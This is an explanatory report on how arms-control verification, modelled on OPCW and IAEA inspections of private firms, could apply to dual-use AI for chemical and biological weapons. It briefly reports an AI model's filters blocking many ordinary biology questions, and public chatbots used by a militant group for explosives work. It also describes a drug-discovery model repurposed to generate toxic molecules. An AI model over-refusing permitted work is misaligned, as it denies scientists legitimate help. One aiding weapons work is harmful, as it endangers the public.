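# Nonproliferation Verification for Dual-Use AI Held by Private Companies

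## What verification is and why private AI is hard to fit into it

Verification, in arms control, means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps to an agreed rule. States have relied on it for decades to limit the spread of nuclear and chemical weapons, an aim known as nonproliferation. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has 193 member states and the authority to send inspectors to any of them. Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems could now make parts of weapons work easier, and private companies own most of the strongest ones. The OPCW has no comparable authority over those companies. Sofi (2026) observed in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering* that the OPCW cannot compel a company in San Francisco to submit its model evaluations for outside review, disclose what its own testers found when they tried to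 misuse the model, or consult anyone before releasing a new version.

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or materials. A dual-use capability is one that serves legitimate science and could also serve weapons work. The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written by a working group of the organisation's scientific advisers, recounts a much-cited case from 2022. Fabio Urbina and colleagues changed the settings of a commercial drug-discovery model and obtained tens of thousands of molecules with very high predicted toxicity, some of them related to known chemical warfare agents. Making the substances would still have required ingredients, equipment and practical experience, all of which the working group counts among the traditional barriers. How far AI lowers such barriers is a question of uplift, which means how much better a person does at a harmful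 task with an AI system than with the other resources available. By this definition, a model that recites a textbook gives almost no uplift to somebody who already owns the book.

A frontier developer is a company, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. It can keep a model's weights (the numbers, learned in training, that make it work) on its own servers and let customers send the model questions. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can run and alter the model. A biological design tool is a more specialised model, trained on biological data, that predicts or generates proteins, genes or genomes.

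The word "safeguards" causes the most trouble because the nuclear and AI fields use it for nearly opposite things. Nuclear safeguards are the accounting and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The IAEA's glossary (2022) traces them to the agency's 1956 statute and the nuclear treaty that followed. An AI company's safeguards are the measures it takes to stop its models from helping with weapons, such as training a model to refuse certain requests. Nuclear safeguards have an outsider check whoever holds the material, whereas a company's safeguards restrain its own customers and need not involve an outsider. A developer's claim that its safeguards are strong therefore still needs to be verified.

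### Whom the treaties bind

Nonproliferation rests mainly on three treaties. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, five nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, while all other parties promise not to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention each apply the same ban to every party. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) puts the number of parties to the Biological Weapons Convention at 187, but that convention has no inspectorate.

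All three bind states, and they reach companies only through their governments. For chemicals, Wasil and colleagues explain that each member state sets up a national authority to deal with the OPCW and secures compliance at home through legislation. A chemical plant admits inspectors because its government has promised inspections and passed the law needed to carry them out. Sofi's complaint therefore needs qualifying, because the OPCW's rights are against states and it cannot command a chemical company either. The convention does cover AI indirectly, since a state that used a model to develop a chemical weapon would still break the ban. But no state has promised, under the convention, to declare an AI model or open one to inspection.

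Copying the NPT would not solve the problem either, because it requires only states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections. An AI agreement with the same exemption would not require inspections in the United States or China, which Wasil and colleagues call the world's two leading AI powers.

The OPCW's advisers write that the organisation "does not have a mandate to provide governance for the misuse of AI", and their recommendations stay within that limit. They recommend that its secretariat keep a list of vendors whose AI tools plan chemical synthesis, with special attention to those that give the public access without any checks, and try to make these companies aware of the risks. They also see a role for the OPCW in shaping certification standards. These measures might do some good, but a vendor that ignored the secretariat would break no rule.

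Companies have begun hiring their own staff for this work. Anthropic advertised for a policy manager for chemical weapons and high-yield explosives, with at least five years' experience in chemical weapons or explosives defence, and OpenAI reportedly sought a researcher on biological and chemical risks. Sofi likens these people to the verification officers of international bodies, except that they answer to a board and a chief executive. The comparison is too generous. An employee who tests the employer's model and writes up the result is doing the job of chemical plant staff who prepare a declaration, which a verification officer then checks independently.

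### From rule to response

Verification is a sequence of steps that starts with a rule. The party bound by the rule formally declares what it holds or does. Inspectors then need access to places, records or people so they can check the declaration by measuring, taking samples and comparing records with what is physically there. An authorized body then judges their findings. If it finds a violation, a response should follow.

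Iran's nuclear programme went through the whole chain, as Wasil and colleagues describe. The rule was the NPT. Iran's declarations left out important work, which an opposition group exposed in 2002. IAEA inspectors then found violations, and the agency reported Iran to the United Nations Security Council because it has no power to punish anyone itself. Sanctions followed, and in 2015 Iran agreed to limits and closer monitoring in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018 and brought its sanctions back, and Iran gradually stopped complying, although inspections continued. The response to Iran's violations depended on politics that inspectors do not control.

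The first difficulty with verifying private AI is that a company can rewrite its own commitments, which leaves a verifier nothing fixed to check against. In February 2026 Anthropic issued a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for catastrophic risks. Earlier versions had committed it to pause development if it could not show adequate safety measures before a model crossed a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which stricter measures are meant to apply. The new version, as Sofi recounts, replaced that commitment with public goals that the company describes as non-binding. Anthropic's reason was that one company's restraint achieves little while its competitors press ahead. That may well be right, and it is also the best argument for a common rule.

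Sofi would begin with the declaration, by requiring every developer in the industry to submit its CBRN evaluations to an external body with the expertise to assess them. This would be a real change, but it would produce only a declaration, which can be wrong in more than one way.

### Correct and complete

A declaration can misstate what it lists or leave things out. To check that it is correct, inspectors go to the listed items and compare them with the declaration. To check that it is complete, they have to establish that nothing is missing, and they cannot learn from the list where to look for undeclared items.

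For two decades the IAEA mostly checked whether states' declarations were correct. Its inspectors visited declared facilities one at a time and examined declared material. In 1991 they uncovered a clandestine weapons programme in Iraq. The agency already had the legal power to look further but had not made a habit of using it. The standard text for inspection agreements covers "all" nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, and its drafters had rejected a proposal to limit inspection to what the state reported. Between 1991 and 1993 the agency's governing bodies confirmed that it had both the right and the duty to verify that declarations were complete.

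Syria shows how long that can take. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared 26 sites. The United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*, an account of a Security Council briefing, reports that more than 100 other sites may have been involved. The decisive change was the fall of the Assad government, because the new government let inspectors start on those sites. The OPCW (2026) told its Executive Council that since March 2025 its staff had visited 20 locations and taken 19 samples, and that the Syrian authorities had handed over boxes holding more than 50,000 pages of documents. In May 2026, more than twelve years after Syria joined the convention, the inspectors found a large quantity of undeclared chemical weapons, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026).

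An opposition group exposed the omission in Iran, defectors exposed the one in the Soviet biological weapons programme, and the one in Syria came to light only after a change of regime. Inspectors can also discover an omission themselves, as they did in North Korea. In the early 1990s the IAEA's findings did not match North Korea's first report of its nuclear material. The mismatch raised doubts about whether the report was complete, and the agency asked to see two further sites. North Korea refused, and in April 1993 the agency's board reported the country to the Security Council. A check on the report's correctness had produced evidence about its completeness.

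### Why a model does not fit the accounts

That kind of inference depends on what the inspectors are counting. Nuclear material is physical, scarce and measurable, so a shortfall in a store is evidence that some has been removed. A model is a file, and copying it leaves the original in place, so no account shows a loss. Further training can also change a model after an inspector has examined it. The same model can help one person look for a medicine and another look for a poison, and switching to the harmful use may take only a different question. Uranium also has peaceful and military uses, but to switch between them a state has to move or process it in plants that inspectors know how to look for.

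An AI company's declaration would be correct if the test results it reported for the named models were true. It would be complete if it included every model in internal use, every altered version and every unwelcome result. An omission would not create a shortfall that revealed it.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI and found that they cite much the same differences: AI is software rather than physical material, it progresses quickly, private industry develops it whereas nuclear technology began under state control, and there is no agreement about its danger like the one that followed Hiroshima. Sastry and colleagues, in one of those works, add that releasing a model's trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

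Baker, whose 2023 study Hatz discusses, argues more hopefully that the difficulties might be reduced to a level that nuclear arms control has already managed, provided that verifiers concentrate on hardware, above all the advanced chips on which companies train their models. Inspectors can count chips because they are physical, which partly makes up for the difficulty of verifying a model that exists as a file. A chip count is evidence of how much training a company could do, but it doesn't show whether the finished model would help anyone with a weapon, and a specialised model may need few chips.

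Chemical inspectors face a similar problem. The OPCW's advisers warn that monitoring purchases of chemicals and equipment may be incomplete once people can combine AI design tools with laboratories that run experiments for remote customers. Signs of misuse would then increasingly appear in how people use computer platforms.

### What there would be to verify

"Verifying an AI model" can mean finding out what the model can do, whether the company's safeguards work, or what users do with the model. To learn what a model can do, testers need to ask it hard questions with the safeguards switched off, since a refusal may hide an ability. To learn whether the safeguards work, testers have to leave them on and try to get past them, and a good result covers only the attempts they made. The evidence of what users do is in records held by whoever runs the model, and those records also contain the private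 business of many innocent people.

A good answer to one of these questions does not imply a good answer to the others. A very capable model behind effective company safeguards might worry an inspector less than a weaker model with none. The answers diverge most for open-weight models. Anyone can test what such a model can do without the developer's permission, but whoever downloads it can also remove the company's safeguards, and nobody keeps a central record of its use.

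The OPCW's advisers propose a list of warning signs that would help member states' authorities recognise misuse of AI. Their draft includes unusual patterns of queries on synthesis-planning platforms and anonymised connections for sensitive requests. These signs are sensible, but the company running the platform would normally see them first. A national authority would need the company to report them or a law giving it access.

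AI has another role in this field as a tool for inspectors, and discussions often mix the two roles. In November 2026, the British government told the OPCW's members in a single sentence that AI offers opportunities for verification and could change the threat they face (Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*). The working group's report keeps the roles separate. Half of its sixteen recommendations concern the OPCW's own tools, training and staff, including software to read and organise states' declarations under human supervision, models to help identify chemicals from instrument readings, simulations to train inspectors, and a secure chatbot. These may make chemical inspection quicker and better, but they will not help anyone inspect an AI developer, because the declarations that the software reads come from states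 and concern chemicals.

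## Which companies and institutions hold the relevant AI capabilities

A government has to know who has a dual-use AI capability before it can require them to declare it. The holders include the well-known AI companies, but also universities and non-profit institutes that build biological design tools, and software firms that sell programs for working out how to make a given molecule. Other businesses rent out computers, or robotic laboratories where customers can turn a design into a substance. An inspector would find something different at each of these organizations, and outsiders can already see far more of what some of them do than others.

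| Holder | What it holds | Who can use it | Who outside can see in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed frontier developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind) | Weights of the strongest general models; records of their use | The public, with some abilities blocked; vetted users get more | Evaluators and government partners whom the company lets in |
| Open-weight developers (Moonshot AI, Alibaba, Z.ai, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Amazon) | Unreleased models and training data; no control over published copies | Anyone with a powerful enough server, or a customer of someone who has one | Anyone can test a published model; nobody can see all its uses |
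| Makers of biological design tools (the Arc Institute with Stanford University; Google DeepMind) | Models trained on biological data; the decision on which data to leave out | Depends on the tool | Mainly other scientists, through published papers |
| Vendors of synthesis-planning software | Programs that propose ways to make a molecule; sometimes records of queries | Subscribers and industrial clients; anyone, if the tool is open-source | Usually only the vendor or the client |
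| Cloud laboratories | Robots, instruments and materials; records of the jobs they run | Remote customers | The operator sees the jobs; others depend on the operator |
| Cloud computing providers | Servers, some of them running open-weight models | Paying customers | The provider, if it keeps records |

### Closed developers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind now run trusted access programmes, which give vetted users abilities that the companies block for the public, according to the Financial Times' *‘One screw-up ... and we will destroy any remaining trust’* (2026). Anthropic's leading model, Fable, passes most biology and chemistry requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, which is considered safer in those fields.

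When Anthropic launched Fable 5, its filters also blocked many ordinary biology questions. An August 2026 update cut these false alarms by about 85% (Hindustan Times, 2026), and in September the company began to open more of the model to vetted life scientists. OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a life-sciences model, in April, and later extended access to government partners and began sponsoring vetted developers of pandemic preparedness tools.

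Anthropic states that Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, but a verifier who tested only the public version would mostly miss this ability. Outsiders get closer access only by arrangement with the company. Developers often work with specialist evaluators such as SecureBio and Red Queen Bio. In late 2026 the British government set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, partly to prevent AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The lab will have £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google DeepMind will look to give it trusted access to its Gemini models and its specialised scientific ones. This is probably the best access to closed models that any government has arranged for biology. But the lab is in a weak position to inspect OpenAI and Anthropic, because they may provide two-thirds of its money.

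Public versions of AI models reach people whom the developers' policies exclude. The militant group Boko Haram used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, SpaceXAI's Grok and DeepSeek, including for work on explosive devices, according to University of Cambridge research cited by the Financial Times. These were conventional weapons, so the case is not evidence of CBRN uplift. It does show that such a group can use models from American and Chinese developers at the same time, in which case no single company would see all of its requests.

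### Open-weight developers and how far behind they are

Most of the strongest open-weight models come from China. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026. *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* (Hindustan Times, 2026) describes it as only slightly less capable than the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The other Chinese developers the article names are Alibaba, Z.ai, DeepSeek and MiniMax.

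Once a developer publishes a model's weights, others can run the model without the developer's involvement. Almost any cloud provider can sell access to an open-weight model. DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million tokens (the units of text used for billing) for one of its own models when the cheapest outside provider charged $0.18. A customer who chose the cheaper provider would leave no record with DeepSeek, and a user who ran the model on a private machine would leave no record with anyone else. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, calls the result "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". It also lists benefits, including lower costs and the ability to keep private data on one's own systems, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* (2026).

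How much this matters for verification depends on how good the published models are. The usual measure is the lag, the time an open-weight model takes to match a score that a closed model has reached. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the latest estimate, which puts Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's open-weight model Ergo 177 days behind on 3 December 2026.

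Other measurements mostly give a longer lag. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the average lag since January at four months on an index that combines many tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (2026) later gave a lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities. AISI found a lag of four to seven months in the same field, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and placed it about eight months behind the leading American models. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* (2026) cautions that the centre probably has its own political agenda, and that an independent index shows a steady gap while the centre finds a widening one.

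Part of the disagreement comes from the tests, because developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to do well on public questions. A LessWrong analysis, *how far behind are open models*, compared public tests with private ones and found that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Raschka's 93-day figure for Kimi, the gap would be about six months. The analysis also notes that private tests can overstate the gap, because the people who run them often reach Chinese models through outside providers, and a provider that runs a model badly lowers its score.

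Three to eight months is therefore a fair range for the lag in general ability. None of these studies measured the lag in weapons-relevant biology or chemistry, which could be longer or shorter. If it is roughly similar, a check that covers only closed developers would help for less than a year before somebody publishes a model of comparable strength.

Because the weights were public, the American centre could also check a Chinese company's claim without an inspection agreement. In its technical report, DeepSeek presented V4 as roughly equal to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but the centre tested it and found it closer to the older GPT-5.

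### Specialised tools and facilities for hire

Training a strong general-purpose model takes enormous computing power, so few organisations can do it. A relatively small model can design working biological material if it is trained on the right genetic or structural data, the Hindustan Times notes, so other kinds of organisation can hold this capability. *Scientists use AI to design new viruses for the first time* (Ozkan, 2026) describes the Arc Institute, which built the genome models Evo 1 and Evo 2 with Stanford scientists, as a Californian non-profit devoted to "high-risk, high-reward" research. Large companies also make specialised tools, such as Google's ProtNLM, which reads the amino acid sequences of proteins. A rule written for frontier developers would cover Google because of Gemini but not the Arc Institute.

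The chemical counterpart is synthesis-planning software. A chemist names a target molecule, and the program works backwards to find simpler ingredients and the steps for turning them into the target. The OPCW's working group found such programs sold as online subscriptions, as software that companies install on their own machines, and as parts of automated laboratories. Others are open-source tools that anyone can download and run. Some vendors do little or nothing to check who their users are. Where the program runs matters to an inspector as much as who sells it, because an online vendor can keep a record of each query, whereas any record from a locally installed program belongs to the customer.

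Cloud laboratories run physical experiments for customers anywhere in the world. Customers send instructions through a website, and the operator's robots carry them out around the clock. In the more advanced self-driving laboratories, software also reads the results and chooses the next experiment. The working group says public information on the number of cloud laboratories is limited. It relies on a 2025 study by RAND, an American research institute, which identified 15 organisations that run them. Their customers include pharmaceutical and materials companies, which value the speed and the access to expensive instruments.

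A cloud laboratory is the holder in the table that a chemical inspector would find most familiar, because it has an address, a stock of materials and machines that need maintenance. It may also keep a digital record of every job, although the working group warns that this depends on how the operator designs and runs the system.

Cloud computing providers are harder to classify. A provider may know only that a customer has rented some processors, or it may host an open-weight model and process the questions itself. Even a provider that hosts the model may have no records to show an inspector, because some promise to retain no data. The LessWrong analysis mentions testers who choose such providers to keep their questions private, and a weapons maker could want the same privacy.

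### Chemical weapons

Making a weapon requires knowledge, materials and practical skill. AI mainly supplies knowledge, so it matters most where lack of knowledge is the obstacle.

The need for practical experience has considerably held back people seeking chemical weapons. The OPCW's working group counts this experience, which includes solving problems at the bench and scaling up production, among the traditional barriers. Planning software can take over some of the thinking and shorten the search for a workable synthesis route, but it does not supply the ingredients. A determined group can still get past the material obstacles without any AI, as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo did before it released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands.

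*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* describes a 2022 experiment in which Fabio Urbina and colleagues used a drug-discovery model to generate tens of thousands of molecules predicted to be toxic. The result is easy to overinterpret. The predictions do not establish that the molecules are as poisonous as the model estimates. The experiment also did not measure uplift, because it did not compare people who had the model with people who had only a library. Known agents already exist, so a long list of new candidates may not be what a would-be attacker lacks.

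The study is strong evidence, though, about who holds a dual-use capability. An ordinary commercial tool produced toxic designs without new equipment or a delivery of chemicals, and a visitor to the company's premises would have noticed nothing. The episode also matters for chemical inspectors, who rely heavily on lists of named chemicals. The working group points out that thousands of possible relatives of known agents may fall outside present controls, and it wants the OPCW to use similar models to learn which deserve attention.

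### Biological weapons

Biology worries specialists more, partly because living things reproduce, so a weapons programme need not use up large stocks of a scarce material that inspectors could weigh. Knowledge and laboratory skill therefore make up more of the barrier, and several technologies are lowering it at once. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, lists AI's help with biological knowledge and design, cheaper DNA sequencing and synthesis, and laboratory automation. It argues that abilities once limited to state-sponsored programmes are reaching new actors.

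The clearest demonstration of AI design in biology had a medical aim. Bacteriophages are viruses that infect bacteria, and doctors hope to use them where antibiotics fail. In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI model could compose a bacteriophage's whole genome, which nobody had yet done. They used Evo 1 and Evo 2 to generate thousands of candidates, with a small, well-studied natural bacteriophage as the template. They chose 302, managed to build 285, and tested those on a harmless strain of bacteria.

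Sixteen of the 285 designs tested worked (5.6%). Evo 1 produced 12 of them from 227 designs (5.3%), and the newer Evo 2 produced 4 from 58 (6.9%), a difference too small to mean much with so few successes. A mixture of the new viruses also overcame two bacterial strains that had become resistant to the template virus, which a mixture of its natural relatives failed to do.

One in eighteen is a high success rate for a search through genomes, because a single change can ruin a genome. The result is still far from a weapon, since bacteriophages do not infect people, the template has only 11 genes, and the work took an expert team with a well-equipped laboratory. Science News' *AI generated its first working genome* reports that the team left viral pathogens out of the training data for fear that the AI might design something harmful to people. King and colleagues write that this kind of exclusion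 kept the basic version of Evo 2 from designing viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms.

The protection therefore depended on the makers' choice about their data, which an outsider could confirm only by examining that data or testing the model. Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026) reports that Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University, in a commentary accompanying the paper, called for laws requiring screening of orders for synthetic genetic material. Screening applies at a different point in the process, since each of the 285 genomes had to be made into physical DNA before it could do anything.

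The biological danger added by general-purpose models is less certain. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told the Financial Times that scientists have not reached a consensus on the level of risk. Steph Guerra of RAND explained that the question is hard to settle because a full test would mean watching someone build a biological weapon, which nobody can responsibly do. Researchers instead run uplift trials on safer tasks.

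### Nuclear and radiological weapons

A nuclear explosive needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either takes the kind of industrial plant that nuclear safeguards are designed to monitor. AI might save a state's engineers some time, but the material would remain the obstacle for a small group, even with a model that explained weapons physics perfectly.

A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Because it is much simpler than a nuclear weapon, AI has less to add. Anyone who wants one must obtain a radioactive source, so guarding and tracking these sources does more good than restricting what a chatbot can explain about them.

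Anthropic has worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the country's nuclear warheads, to assess the nuclear risks of its model, because neither could do this properly alone. Anthropic has the model and can see how people use it. But governments keep the details of weapon design secret, so the company's staff cannot be sure which answers about nuclear physics are harmless and which would help a weapons programme. The NNSA has the classified information needed to judge that, but it does not have the model.

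In biology, no institution holds the relevant knowledge as exclusively as the NNSA does for nuclear weapons. Pharmaceutical companies routinely handle dangerous material under their own protocols, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that the company could base its vetting of scientists on those protocols. An international inspectorate would struggle to fill the NNSA's role, because a nuclear-weapon state is unlikely to give foreign inspectors the secrets they would need to grade a model's answers. On nuclear weapons, the state that hosts the company may therefore have to do the testing and ask others to trust the result.

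### How many sites there would be to verify

Nuclear and chemical plants are fixed sites that need deliveries, staff and power, and a government can list them. The list may be incomplete, as Syria's was, but each site missing from Syria's list was still a place that someone could visit.

By that standard, the closed developers look easy to inspect. This section has named ten companies that make general-purpose models, open or closed, and RAND's 15 cloud laboratory organisations are fewer than the 26 sites that Syria declared. A closed model runs on many servers at once, but inspectors need to examine only one copy if the company can prove that the copies are identical. However, an inspectorate would depend heavily on the consent of two governments, because the developers are mostly in the United States and China.

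The number of holders grows when specialised tools are included. A university group may be able to train a useful biological model, and a synthesis-planning program may be installed on the machines of every client that bought it. Few of these holders employ anyone to prepare declarations. Requiring one from each would burden many harmless laboratories, so a verifier would need some way to tell which tools warrant a declaration.

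Counting the sites that hold an open-weight model is not useful, because deleting one copy leaves every other copy in use, whereas sealing an undeclared store of plutonium leaves its owner with less. Inspecting the developer is useful before it publishes the weights, while it is the only holder and can still decide whether to release them. After that, inspectors can only check the places where designs are made into physical products, such as cloud laboratories and companies that make DNA to order.

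## How chemical and nuclear treaties inspect private firms

The OPCW and the IAEA already inspect private businesses, including chemical works, nuclear fuel factories and commercial uranium enrichment plants. Britain alone receives about ten OPCW inspections a year, according to the UK government's guide for firms, *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016). Many of these firms have trade secrets, and some hold technology that their own governments want to keep from other states. An AI developer would object to inspection on both grounds, so how the OPCW and the IAEA overcame these objections is relevant to AI verification.

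### How a treaty reaches a company

The treaties bind states, so inspectors reach a company through its government and a national law. The national authority collects data from firms, sends it to the international body and escorts the inspectors. In Britain the law is the Chemical Weapons Act 1996, and the authority is part of the energy department. The Australian Government (1994) went further, giving itself legal powers to issue and revoke permits for chemical facilities, require records, and send national inspectors to check a firm's compliance.

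The practical rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention are in its annexes, which have the same legal force as its main articles, as the U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis* notes. States therefore have little room to weaken these procedures.

Similarly, a state's agreement with the IAEA covers peaceful nuclear material whether a ministry or a company owns it. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) explain in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* that the agreement covers such material on the state's territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere.

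The arrangement gives a government a strong reason to discipline its own firms. If a British company kept poor records or shut inspectors out, other states would suspect Britain of breaking the convention, and the company could face prosecution at home.

### Lists, thresholds and purposes

The convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, according to their history as weapons and their use in industry. A fourth category takes in plants that make other organic chemicals. The UK government's guide gives these conditions for inspection:

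| Category | Chemicals | Which sites the OPCW can inspect | Minimum notice | Longest inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Made or used as weapons, with little or no other use | Every declared production facility | 24 hours | No limit |
| Schedule 2 | Could serve as weapons or ingredients; limited commercial use | Those above 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes a year, depending on the chemical | 48 hours | 96 hours |
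| Schedule 3 | Past weapons or ingredients that industry uses in large amounts | Those that produce over 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other organic chemicals | On no schedule | Those that produce over 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours | 24 hours |

The last category is unusual because it concerns what a plant could make. According to the American *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*, firms declare these plants so that governments can identify facilities capable of producing chemical weapons or their ingredients. Inspectors may therefore visit a factory with versatile equipment even if it has never handled a listed chemical.

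The ban in the Chemical Weapons Convention is much wider than its lists. Under the general purpose criterion, it covers every toxic chemical, and every ingredient for one, unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine and protection against chemical weapons. If someone wanted to poison people with one of the molecules that Urbina's drug-discovery model proposed, making it would break the ban even though no list names it. The convention also counts equipment as a weapons factory if it was built to make an unlisted chemical that could serve as a weapon and has no permitted use above one tonne a year in the country.

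Inspectors cannot routinely check compliance with the criterion, because they would have to know what people intend. In practice, they select sites based on the chemical lists and tonnages. A laboratory that makes a few kilograms of an unlisted poison is bound by the ban, but it may never have to declare anything.

### One plastics maker

Suppose a British company makes 250 tonnes of phosgene a year and uses it all to make polycarbonate plastic. Armies used phosgene as a poison gas in the First World War, and the Chemical Weapons Convention now lists it in Schedule 3. The convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* requires a state to declare every site with a plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in a year, so the company has to report to the national authority.

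A company in Britain declares its name and address, the location and main activities of the plant, the chemical, the purpose and an approximate amount. Britain passes this information to the OPCW as a forecast at least 60 days before the year begins, and as a record within 90 days after it ends. The form gives the amount only as a range, so the OPCW cannot tell from it whether a company in the band from 200 to 1,000 tonnes made 250 tonnes or 950.

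A competitor that made 29 tonnes of phosgene would not have to declare it, even though that amount is dangerous. The threshold reflects the amount of phosgene that industry normally uses, and it keeps the number of declarations manageable.

Because the company makes more than 200 tonnes, the OPCW can inspect it. Software picks sites at random, with weights for geographical balance and for what the OPCW knows about each site. No site receives more than two of these visits a year. Each country also has a yearly limit for Schedule 3 sites and sites making other organic chemicals combined: three inspections plus 5% of the declared sites, or 20 inspections, whichever is lower. A country with 100 such sites would receive at most eight visits a year. The limit reaches its maximum of 20 at 340 sites, so in a country with 1,000 sites the inspectors could visit no more than 2% of them in a year. Under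 these limits, our plastics maker might go a long time without an inspection.

The OPCW gives at least 120 hours' notice of an inspection, and the national authority telephones the company at once. Two to four inspectors usually come. British officials meet them at the airport and check their passports, written mandate and equipment. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires the OPCW to certify the equipment in advance. Two officials and a technical adviser from the defence laboratory at Porton Down normally escort the inspectors.

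The inspectors arrive knowing little about the site, so the company first briefs them for up to three hours. They then tour the phosgene plant and its control room, but the UK government tells firms to expect requests to see warehouses, waste treatment, disused plants, the fire station and the first-aid room as well. Its checklist for Schedule 2 sites also mentions special air filters, detectors and the medicines in stock, presumably because a plant secretly making something far more poisonous would need them to protect its workers.

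Inspectors mainly check that the site makes no Schedule 1 chemical, and they can take samples to do this. They also use a mass balance to check the declared figures against the company's own records. If the company started the year with 2 tonnes in stock and made 250, it has to account for 252 tonnes as plastic, sales, waste, losses or remaining stock. Its invoices, delivery notes and production logs have to match these figures. To declare a false figure, the company would need false records that agreed with one another and with the amount in the tanks.

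The inspection lasts at most 24 hours unless both sides agree to extend it. Within another 24 hours the inspectors write a preliminary report, which the company can read and correct before everyone signs. They grade any problem they find. Slips such as a wrong address are common and only need correcting next time. Inspectors record an undeclared plant or a badly wrong tonnage as an "issue requiring further attention". The most serious grade, "uncertainty", is very rare, and inspectors use it when they cannot confirm that nothing forbidden took place because papers are missing or access was restricted.

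The visit is a good test of whether a declared plant does what its owner says, but a weaker test of whether the owner did something else last month. Five days' notice is enough time to stop a process and clean up, though perhaps not to remove every trace.

### Keeping secrets and looking for undeclared sites

Managed access is a set of inspection rules that let a site protect its secrets while still answering the inspectors' question. A company can cover equipment, log off computers, clear papers from desks or limit how many inspectors enter a room. It can also offer random selective access, where inspectors choose, for example, one filing cabinet out of many and see its contents with unrelated secrets removed. Because the company cannot predict the choice, finding nothing suspicious in one cabinet is some evidence that the others are clean too.

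The company still has to show that it complies. The UK government warns firms that routine use of these measures will arouse suspicion and lead to more questions. Covering a machine that has nothing to do with phosgene is reasonable, but covering half the phosgene plant would probably lead inspectors to report an "uncertainty".

Further rules protect what inspectors do learn. They can ask only for information necessary for the inspection, and their colleagues in The Hague can see it only if their work requires it. Inspectors lock and seal their on-site office overnight. Before the inspectors leave, the British escorts check that the team has erased its hard drives and is taking no documents without the company's consent. Unauthorised disclosure is a crime under the British act.

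Firms still have good reason to worry, because the Chemical Weapons Convention exempts the OPCW from liability when its staff leak a secret. Inspectors also have diplomatic immunities, as India's National Authority for the convention tells its industry. The director-general can waive an inspector's immunity, but that may not help a company that has already lost its advantage to a rival.

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member state request a challenge inspection of any place in another member state, declared or not. The inspected state gets 12 hours' notice, and inspectors can work around the clock for up to 84 hours. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop a request only if three-quarters of its members vote against it.

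No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, according to the UK government, although several have held practice exercises. The reasons are probably political. A government that requests an inspection makes a public accusation, may have to reveal intelligence, and risks embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing. It can also expect a request in return. Challenge inspections may still deter some cheating, but the record offers no way to measure that, and the OPCW has never tested this tool, its strongest, against a company that wanted to hide something.

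### The American exceptions

The United States put the convention into domestic law with the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. Firms deal mainly with the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. For example, the Code of Federal Regulations' *General Information and Overview of the Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (2006) requires them to notify the bureau at least 45 days before most exports or imports of a Schedule 1 chemical.

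The US Constitution protects businesses from unreasonable searches, so inspectors need the owner's consent or a warrant. For a routine inspection, the government can obtain an administrative warrant by showing a judge that it chose the site under a reasonable, neutral scheme. For a challenge inspection, the Senate insisted on a criminal warrant, which requires probable cause. Probable cause could be hard to show if the evidence came from a foreign government that refused to share it with an American court.

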